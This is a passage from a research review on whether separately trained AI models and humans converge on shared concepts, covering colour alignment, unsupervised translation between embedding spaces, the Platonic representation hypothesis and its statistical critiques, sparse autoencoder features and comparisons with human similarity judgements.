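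Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used this method on 93 colours. They used ratings by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness of how different pairs of colours looked. They also asked OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from their web colour codes, and calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour systems, RGB and LAB. The table compares each set of distances with the ratings from people with typical vision.

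| Source of distances | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match about 1% of the colours. The correlation is a standard measure of representational similarity, which assumes that we already know which colours correspond. LAB did nearly as well as GPT-4 on this measure but failed at matching, so two schemes can be broadly similar and still differ too much in detail for their individual concepts to be matched by structure alone. A low matching rate can also hide some agreement, because GPT-3.5's colours were often matched to a similar shade, which counted as a mistake.

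In *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, Kawakita found that the method also works between people with typical colour vision, but not between them and people with colour blindness. It would fail for everyone if moving every hue a third of the way round the colour circle left all the similarities between colours unchanged, because one person's red would then match another's green as well as it matched their red. The actual similarities are uneven, which favours some colour vocabularies over others and may also make the matching possible.

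GPT-4 learned about colour from material that people had produced, so it didn't discover these relations independently. Kawakita and colleagues point out that both the model and the participants probably had an English-language background. They also compared the model's answers, which may differ from its internal representations.

### Translating words without a dictionary

Computer scientists had already tried structural matching on entire vocabularies. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the word embeddings of different languages formed similar shapes. They used a small dictionary to learn a linear map (a combination of operations such as rotating and stretching) that moved words in one language close to their translations in another.

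By 2017 several groups were matching words across languages without a dictionary. They trained one network to map, say, English word vectors into the Spanish space, and a second network to distinguish the mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones. They adjusted the first network to make the second one fail. Alexis Conneau and colleagues correctly translated about four in five words from English to Spanish this way.

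The method worked much less well for more distant languages. In 2018 Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that it failed almost completely between English and either Finnish or Estonian. Finnish nouns have many different endings where English uses prepositions, so a word and its translation can have different neighbours. The method also did much worse when the texts in the two languages came from different domains. Søgaard and colleagues made it more reliable by using words spelled the same in both languages as hints.

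Many of the successful methods therefore used more than structure. Dar (2025) notes in *mini-vec2vec* that they relied on features of vocabularies, such as word frequencies and words that two languages share. The method in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) still often needed some known pairs to match English with French. As with the multilingual ontology track, these failures don't show that speakers of the two languages have different concepts.

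### vec2vec

Whole passages are harder to match than words, because there is no fixed vocabulary to pair up. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single point so that a search engine can find similar passages. One model embedded a million passages, and another embedded a different million. From these points alone, vec2vec had to learn to predict where the second model would place a passage that only the first had embedded.

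vec2vec converts points from both models into a common space, and from there into the space of either model. Its training penalises four kinds of failure:

- A second network can distinguish translated points from real ones.
- A point changes when vec2vec converts it into the common space and straight back.
- A point changes when vec2vec translates it into the other model's space and back again.
- Translation changes how similar points are to one another.

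The first penalty makes the two clouds of points overlap, but a translation could do that and still mismatch meanings, for example by placing recipes where the second model puts tax advice. The fourth penalty makes such mismatches less likely because it preserves the relations between passages. When Jha and colleagues removed either the third or the fourth penalty, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

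In the main test, the researchers used vec2vec to translate one model's points for 65,536 new passages, in batches of 8,192. They counted a translated point as correct if it landed closer to the second model's point for the same passage than to that model's points for the rest of the batch. They tested 20 translations between five models. In the 14 between models built on different underlying networks, vec2vec was right 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, almost none of the points in these 14 cases matched.

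The other six translations were between three models built on BERT, an earlier language model. Their points matched 99% to 100% of the time without any translation, presumably because the models had all inherited their coordinates from this common source.

Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs for vec2vec. When they trained it 15 times on one pair of unrelated models, only three runs reached 80% accuracy. They had trained it on questions and Wikipedia passages, and it worked less well on medical records, matching between 1% and 60% of them across models with different underlying networks. In translations to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Even imperfect translations can be a security risk. For some pairs of models, the researchers recovered information from up to 80% of a sample of 50 emails using only the translated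 points.

Dar then showed that a much simpler method, mini-vec2vec, works as well or better. It sorts each model's points into about 20 clusters and pairs the clusters so that their similarities agree as closely as possible. It uses these pairs to calculate a rough rotation from one space to the other, then improves it by repeatedly matching nearby points. The method was right 96% to 100% of the time on the same 20 translations. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Its success is also stronger evidence of common structure, because a rotation preserves all distances, whereas vec2vec can distort one space to fit another.

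Narayanaswamy and colleagues applied a similar idea to pairs of identical image networks trained separately on the same pictures. They rotated one network's representations to fit the other's, then joined the early layers of the first network to the later layers of the second. The combined network was 96.6% accurate on handwritten digits, compared with 96.8% when they used known pairs to find the rotation. On a harder test with 100 categories, the figures were 31.2% and 34.5%. The researchers suggest that the method works better when the representations have less symmetry, as it did for Anna and Ben.

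### Common structure from common sources

When the concepts in two models can be matched by structure alone, the concepts relate to one another in similar ways in both models. This similarity can't come from shared labels, though it may come from shared sources. Both sets of passages for vec2vec came from one collection, so they covered the same subjects in similar proportions even though no passage appeared in both. The models had different training data, but all of them had learned from human writing.

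Jha and colleagues see their results as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic representation hypothesis. They propose that networks with the same training objective and the same type of data, such as text, converge on a common structure even if their designs and training examples differ. They add that a program can learn to translate between such networks without paired examples. This is close to the convergent abstraction hypothesis because it limits the agreement to learners with similar tasks and similar kinds of data, so it doesn't imply that other learners would form the same concepts.

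Ramidi and Scharp accept that models have a common structure but deny that it must reflect a fundamental level of reality. All the data come from humans on Earth, so the structure could reflect human bodies, surroundings and cultures. A model trained on photographs has the same problem, because people choose what to photograph.

Matches between text models and image models have generally been weaker than matches between text models. We would expect this if shared text produced some of the agreement between text models. But pictures and text also contain different information. A photograph of a coin shows its colour but not what it will buy, so the matches might be weaker even if both kinds of model represented the world accurately.

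A better test would compare a model trained only on text with one trained only on unselected, unlabelled recordings from automatic sensors. If their concepts could be matched by structure alone, shared text couldn't explain the match, because the second model's training data would contain no text.

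## Do separately trained AI models learn the same representations?

Methods such as vec2vec have to work out which items in one model correspond to which items in the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both models the same items, or by giving one model a picture and the other its caption. They can then measure how closely the two models match in which items they represent as similar, and whether better models match more closely.

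### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The present debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. The hypothesis treats images and text as the shadows, and holds that a good enough model of either should recover the same world behind them.

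Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image models, although they had learned only from text. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

- Many tasks: fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so a model that has to do more has fewer options.
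- Large capacity: if one representation is best for a given kind of training, a larger model is more likely to get close to it.
- A bias towards simplicity: a large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger models.

These causes would lead models to form similar representations of anything their data and tasks have in common, including habits of the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions.

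Huh and colleagues also prove that models converge in an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It does best if the similarity it gives to observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur together. If snow and sledges each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50, and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. Now suppose that everything in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The pictures of snow and sledges then occur together exactly as often as the descriptions do, so an image model and a language model both arrive at 3.9.

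Huh and colleagues expect the representations of image and text models to converge only up to a limit set by the information that pictures and text share. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and, to use their example, no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also restrict the hypothesis to models that do many things well, and acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like systems, which could itself produce some of the convergence.

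### Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA

Researchers mostly use two measures of similarity. One, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of an item's k closest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all items. Here is an invented example with six captioned pictures and k = 1.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lion | cat | cat | yes |
| cat | lion | lion | yes |
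| taxi | banana | lorry | no |
| lorry | taxi | taxi | yes |
| banana | taxi | plum | no |
| plum | banana | banana | yes |

The taxi's nearest neighbour is the banana in the image model, because both are yellow, and the lorry in the language model. Four of the six items have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 0.67. Random neighbours would give an expected overlap of 0.2, because each item has five possible neighbours.

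Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each in language and image models. The overlap reached only 0.16, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The agreement is clearly real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

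The other measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes account of how similar every pair of items is. For each model, researchers make a table of these similarities and adjust it so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two tables,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums cover all pairs i and j. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional.

Two models can have perfect neighbour overlap and a low CKA. Suppose one model places the six items along a line, with the lion at 0, the cat at 1, the taxi at 10, the lorry at 11, the banana at 20 and the plum at 21. Another model swaps the vehicles and the fruit, so the banana and plum are at 10 and 11, and the taxi and lorry are at 20 and 21. Every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap with k = 1 is 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because the first model places the animals closer to the vehicles than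 to the fruit, and the second does the opposite.

### How much similarity arises by chance?

A CKA of 0.25 is low, and only slightly higher than chance would produce. If we shuffled the second model's items at random, so that its lion might be paired with the first model's plum, the average CKA would still be 0.2.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that chance similarity had inflated earlier results. Chance similarity grows with the number of dimensions a model uses, so larger models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With 24 layers in one model and 32 in the other, there are 768 scores, and the highest will be partly due to chance.

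To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and recalculated the highest score each time. They then set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. When Gröger and colleagues applied this rule to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with image models about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

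Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove a trend. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10, while a large model's best layer scores 0.40 and its threshold is 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 and 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14, so the small model is now ahead. But the large model's high threshold may come from a different layer, one that happens to use many dimensions. If the layer that scored 0.40 had a threshold of only 0.10 when tested alone, its calibrated score would be 0.33 and the large model would still lead. (These scores are invented.)

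Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with image models, where 1 means larger models always score higher.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the scores grew faster than the thresholds. When Shi and colleagues instead used a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last one, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

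Shi and colleagues' own results are also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The LLaMA-1 trend also reversed, unexpectedly, when they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the highest score. Even neighbour overlap depended on how they prepared the data. Halfway through the layers of the BLOOMZ models, its correlation with model size was 0.84 if they first clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −0.92 if they did not. A trend that depends on such a choice is weak evidence that larger models are approaching a true picture of the world.

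### Links and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and depends on how similar they are. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. It connects the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models have in common.

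In the example of the six items on a line, the first model's tree runs from lion to cat to taxi to lorry to banana to plum. The second model's tree runs from lion to cat to banana to plum to taxi to lorry. The two trees share three of their five links (lion–cat, taxi–lorry and banana–plum).

You et al. found that both the trees and the neighbourhoods of image and language models generally agreed more as the models became more capable, even after calibration. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened for both. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, near or far, and much less on the distances between them.

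The conclusion about distances fits what Gröger and colleagues found, but the evidence for global agreement is weaker. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the example are nearest-neighbour links, although the models arrange the three groups differently. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by image and language models. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but no trend with model size was established.

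### Millions of pictures

With only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. If the collection contains only two cars, an image model and a language model will probably both pick each car as the other's nearest neighbour. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures. Overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

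In a large collection, the image model might match a car with another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it with another car of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. When they compared the nearest 1% of items, whatever the size of the collection, the overlap between the two models' neighbours stayed stable.

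Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among millions of items than among a thousand. This affects what the original test can show more than it affects the finding of Koepke and colleagues, who were deliberately testing finer distinctions. The models also differ in more than how finely they group items. Grouping cars by angle cuts across grouping them by make, much as classes in the product schemes GPC and UNSPSC overlap, so neither model's arrangement simply subdivides the other's.

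Part of the gap exists because captions leave out details such as camera angles, which they rarely mention. Koepke and colleagues therefore used captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved at first but stopped rising at around 100 to 250 words, well below the level of agreement between two image models.

They also tested whether better language models still agree more with image models. Using the original Wikipedia pictures and 55 language models, they found that the trend did not continue among recent models when models were ranked by tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the captions caused this result. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with an image model and score on a test of general knowledge was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed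 captions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a program shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clarity and relevance seem to matter more than length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematics problems, where knowing what things look like helps little.

Overlap between separately trained image and language models rose above 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. It was higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text parts, which its developers had trained to match pictures with captions. But Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pictures, so their results are evidence that the models agree on broad categories and don't address the finding about details.

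### Untrained networks

Shuffling the items shows how similar two models would be if their representations were unrelated, but not how similar they would be if they had learned nothing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested the second case with 14 language models and 800 questions about science, mathematics, everyday situations and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models, whose weights were still random.

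Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Chance could have inflated CKA considerably, but it hardly affects neighbour overlap, which would be about 0.006 by chance alone with five neighbours among 800 questions. The CKA figures are also hard to interpret because Usama and Chang report values between 0.83 and 0.90 for the same trained models elsewhere, and their main text doesn't explain the difference.

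An untrained network has learned nothing about science, but it still transforms its input systematically, so two questions with similar wording may produce similar activity in any network of the same general design. All 14 models were transformers, the design behind most current language models. Their shared design and the wording of the questions can therefore make them agree, just as a shared textbook can make two anatomists agree. If untrained models would also score 0.86, a high score can't show that trained models have learned to represent the world in the same way.

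In this experiment, training reduced agreement between the models, and correct answers did not explain the similarity that remained. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.897 on questions that most models got wrong and 0.830 on those that most got right, though mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Agreement was also much higher in the earlier layers (0.875), before a model's activity could be used to predict whether it would answer correctly, than in the later ones (0.274). Usama and Chang conclude that language models process their input in similar ways but reason about it differently.

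Training can also increase agreement. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. The networks had the same design, but each received its pictures through a different image model. After one round of training, the networks usually agreed less than the image models did. By the tenth round, agreement had often risen again, especially among networks whose image models were transformers. The network that used ResNet, an older image model design, remained different from the rest. It also performed worst in four of the five environments, so its poor performance may explain the difference just as well as its design.

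The result for untrained networks is less of a problem when comparing image models with text models. A photograph of a lion and the sentence "a lion asleep in the grass" share almost no surface features that two untrained networks could both preserve. Agreement between the models must therefore come mostly from training, although people's selection of the training pictures and text is still a common cause of that agreement.

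Even when agreement between models comes from training, it does not show what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an argument by Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it could represent "dog or badly lit horse" and be correct every time. Comparing the system with a second one that had the same pattern would not show which is right. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state.

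Usama and Chang used a pattern they had found in one model to predict whether another model would answer correctly. Their predictions were 66% accurate, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But removing the corresponding information from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers. Two models may therefore contain the same information without relying on it much.

### Which features come back?

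All these measures compare whole representations, but someone monitoring a model for deception needs to find a particular feature. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that split a model's activity into simpler parts.

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. The encoder turns the model's activity x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the few that are not zero:

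x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the model's space, and each a is the strength of one feature. Training adjusts both steps to make the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original. Researchers then label each feature. One feature responds to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes".

If a model really contained a fixed list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that analysed the same model on the same text in the same order. Only the random numbers they started from, set by a "seed", were different. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its directions in both the encoder and the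 decoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two sparse autoencoders shared only 42% of about 32,000 features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000. Even among nine sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

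Some unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the other sparse autoencoder had no equivalent. On average, though, features that appeared with more random seeds were easier to interpret.

These percentages depend on the method. Sparse autoencoders with more features shared a smaller proportion of them, and longer training increased the proportion. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used a different type of sparse autoencoder with fewer features and found that more than 90% were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

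Both sparse autoencoders in each pair were trained on the same model, so their differences can't come from differences between models. This makes comparisons between different models harder to interpret. If only 30% of the features in two models matched, the models might still have identical representations, because two analyses of a single model can differ that much.

### How the geometry can match when the features differ

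A model might represent simple objects by their size, colour and shape, each of which has two possible values. A sparse autoencoder could describe this model with six features: large, small, red, blue, square and circle. Three of them would be active for a large red square. A second autoencoder could use eight features, one for each combination, and only one would be active for the same object. Both could reconstruct the model's activity perfectly.

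Suppose the six simple features are equally strong and their directions are at right angles. The direction for "large red square" then has a cosine of 1/√3, about 0.58, with each of "large", "red" and "square". This is below 0.7, so the two sparse autoencoders would share no features, even though both describe the same points with the same distances between them.

"Large red square" corresponds to three simple features together, just as cmt can express ekaw's class of accepted papers only by combining other terms. A method that finds only one-to-one matches misses such translations, so the figures of 30% and 42% probably understate how much of one feature list can be translated into the other.

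Units can also differ because one model's space is rotated relative to another's. If one model records a town's position as kilometres north and east, and another as kilometres north-east and south-east, the distances between towns are the same in both, but the models have no unit in common. CKA and neighbour overlap are unaffected by such rotations, so a high score on either doesn't show that individual units match. But some units do match. Huh and colleagues cite Amil Dravid and others, who found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of image models.

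In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for why models agree about which objects are neighbours but not about the distances between them. They propose that each object has a few attributes, which are the same for every model, and that a model represents the object by adding up directions for those attributes. Two objects are then similar if they share many attributes, but exactly how similar depends on how much weight the model gives each attribute.

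For example, suppose we compare objects on four attributes: whether they are feline, furry and alive, and what colour they are. A lion shares the first three with a grey cat, but only its colour with a yellow taxi. If all the attributes count equally, the lion's similarity is 0.75 to the cat and 0.25 to the taxi. If colour counts twice as much as each of the other attributes, the similarities change to 0.6 and 0.4, but the cat is still nearer. If colour counts four times as much, the taxi becomes nearer, with 0.57 against 0.43. Models with moderately different weights will therefore agree about clear cases and disagree about close ones, which is roughly what Koepke and colleagues found.

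Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by training sparse autoencoders on a range of image and language models. The resulting lists of features often matched better across images and text than the original representations did. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. They attribute the difference to noise, because models have fewer examples of rare words to learn from.

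These results suggest that models agree because they represent something like shared attributes. This is compatible with the low match between seeds, because measures such as neighbour overlap compare which items have similar lists of features, and two models can agree about that even if few of their features match one to one. If a researcher finds a feature for deception in one model, they therefore can't assume that a sparse autoencoder will find the same feature in another model, or even in the same model when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed.

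## Do AI models learn the concepts that people use?

Two AI models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. To compare a model's concepts with human ones, researchers need data on human judgements. They have used the reference alignments from the ontology contests and millions of answers that psychologists have collected about which objects are alike.

Nearly all the models in these comparisons learned from text, captions or labels that people produced, so the differences between their concepts and human ones are more informative than the similarities.

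### Language models as ontology matchers

The matching program LogMap can refer a pair of classes to an expert when it can't determine whether they correspond. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei and colleagues gave these pairs to language models instead. One question presents "alveolus epithelium", a kind of "lung epithelium", from the mouse ontology and "Alveolar_Epithelium", a kind of "Epithelium", from the human one. The model must answer "true" if they mean the same thing and "false" if they don't. The researchers tested five models, each with six styles of question, on nine pairs of biomedical ontologies.

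The best combination was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with questions in ordinary English that included synonyms. LogMap flagged 259 pairs of mouse and human classes as uncertain. The model accepted about 157 of the 165 pairs that were in the reference alignment and rejected about 70 of the 94 that were not, so it agreed with the reference 88% of the time. Across all nine tasks, the published rates imply that it agreed on about 7,000 of 9,279 pairs, or 76%. It missed the largest share of correct pairs in a task that paired a large ontology of human anatomy with SNOMED CT, where it accepted fewer than half of them.

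Older models accepted too many wrong pairs. In the mouse and human task, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 99% of the correct pairs but also 68% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 59% of the wrong pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 26%. Google has since released much stronger models, which would probably do better.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as its expert, LogMap's average F-measure rose only from 0.737 to 0.749, partly because the model could judge only correspondences that LogMap had proposed. A simulated expert that answers wrongly at random 20% of the time would improve LogMap about as much. Real experts, though, tend to disagree about particular correspondences rather than make mistakes at random. No human expert answered the questions in this experiment, so some of the model's errors may be on matches that experts would also dispute.

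The reference alignments are public, so a model could have memorised the answers. Lushnei and colleagues tested this on one task by giving a model only the identifiers of the two classes, without their names. Its answers were almost useless, which suggests that it had not memorised which identifiers match. But it could still have learned the matches from medical writing, where a textbook may give "internal mammary artery" as another name for the internal thoracic artery. Experts learn such synonyms in the same way. The model's agreement with experts is therefore good evidence that it has absorbed medical usage, but only weak evidence that this usage follows natural boundaries in the body.

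Language models can also look for matches between ontologies. Qiang, Wang and Taylor, in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, describe a program in which language models retrieve information about each class and then compare the candidates. The program did better when both ontologies were in the same language. When the languages differed, it did better if one was English or if the two belonged to the same family. As with earlier matching programs, these differences in performance probably reflect how well the models know the languages, rather than differences between the concepts.

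Qiang and colleagues also warn that one of their smaller models, Llama 3 8B, may treat "A is a subclass of B" and "B is a subclass of A" as contradictory, when together they mean that A and B are equivalent. A model can apparently capture much of what words mean and still mishandle the relations people use to build ontologies.

### Finding dimensions in odd-one-out choices

Asking someone about two labels reveals little about how they organise everything else, so psychologists show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out. In the largest dataset of this kind, 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from a database called THINGS. Those choices cover only about 0.4% of the possible sets of three.

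To explain the choices, a program gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of several unnamed dimensions. It calculates the similarity S of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the results. The probability that someone will pair objects i and j, leaving k as the odd one out, is then

e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

Suppose there are just two dimensions, with invented weights of 2 and 0 for a cat, 1.5 and 0.5 for a ladybird, and 0 and 2 for a fire engine. The similarity is 3 between the cat and the ladybird, 1 between the ladybird and the fire engine, and 0 between the cat and the fire engine. The formula predicts that people will choose the fire engine as the odd one out 84% of the time and the cat 11% of the time.

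The program adjusts the weights to predict people's choices as well as possible while keeping most weights at or near zero. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it, so the two in this example might be called "animal" and "red". The human choices yield 66 dimensions. The list in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) includes "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "tubular", "red" and "feminine (stereotypical)".

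In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models the same 4.7 million questions. ChatGPT-3.5 received a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model. 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and electronics.

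Unlike people, neither model had dimensions for red or black. The models had dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, which did not appear separately in the human results. Some of these differences are a matter of granularity. Vegetables, for example, fall within the human dimension for food. Others reflect a different grouping, such as Gemini's insect dimension, which combined parts of two human ones, "animal-related" and "disgusting".

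A correlation of 0.4 is a lenient standard, because one dimension then accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The models were also early, and ChatGPT was given descriptions from sources such as Wikipedia, which covered the kind of object and not the particular picture that people saw. This could explain why it ignored colour, but Gemini was given the pictures and had no dimension for red either.

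A model can represent how colours relate to one another, as GPT-4 did in the experiment by Kawakita and colleagues, without using colour to compare objects. Still, text may be a poor source for some parts of a concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text failed to reproduce the features connected with the senses and movement.

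### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to VGG-16, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 labelled categories. They simulated 20 million choices by pairing, in each set, the two pictures that produced the most similar activity in the network. This gave 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from the human choices in the same analysis. Overall, the network's similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 with people's.

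Raters who did not know where each dimension came from judged that most of the human dimensions were about what things are. More of the network's dimensions were about what things look like, or mixed the two. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. The bias was smaller in one of them, CLIP, perhaps because it was trained on captions.

The network had a dimension that looked like the human one for animals. The researchers checked their labels for the network's dimensions with several standard tools, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that affected a dimension or generating new pictures that would score highly on it. The results generally fitted the labels. But when they compared the animal dimension with its human counterpart, they found that some pictures of animals scored very low in the network and some pictures of cages and mesh scored high,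 perhaps because cages often appear around animals in photographs. Anyone who had relied on the tools alone would have concluded that the network had a concept of animals.

The comparison may be unfair, because people answering the question have time to think about what objects are and what they are for. Mahner and colleagues accept that human vision might also rely mainly on appearance when it first recognises an object. If so, the network could resemble human sight more than human judgement.

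### Which models choose most like people?

Larger and more capable models don't necessarily match people better. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the size and design of image networks made almost no difference to how well they matched people, while the training data and task mattered much more.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more like a third. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Larger models tended to match people better, but the number of parameters had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for the models' other properties. They also tested OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4, expecting it to show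 roughly how well a model could do. Several weaker open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, and fastText, a simple system that gives each word one fixed embedding, also did notably well.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, best predicted a human-like result. Much of this training uses answers that people have written or preferred, so it could bring a model's concepts closer to human ones. It could also just help the model understand the question. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because nobody trained the same model with and without each ingredient.

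The models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, the opposite of what we might expect if natural categories were the easiest to agree on. But this result compares objects only within each group, for example whether a lion is more like a tiger or a bear, so it doesn't show that the models confuse animals with other things. Each group was also small, since there were only 128 objects in total.

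*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained image networks with the same design and random starting values on the same pictures. Some learned to predict category labels, and others learned to predict a language model's representations of the scenes. The second group's representations fitted people's similarity judgements better. Because the two groups differed only in what they learned to predict, this is direct evidence that human language, passed on through a language model, can bring a network closer to people's judgements than pictures and labels alone do.

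### Broad categories and typical members

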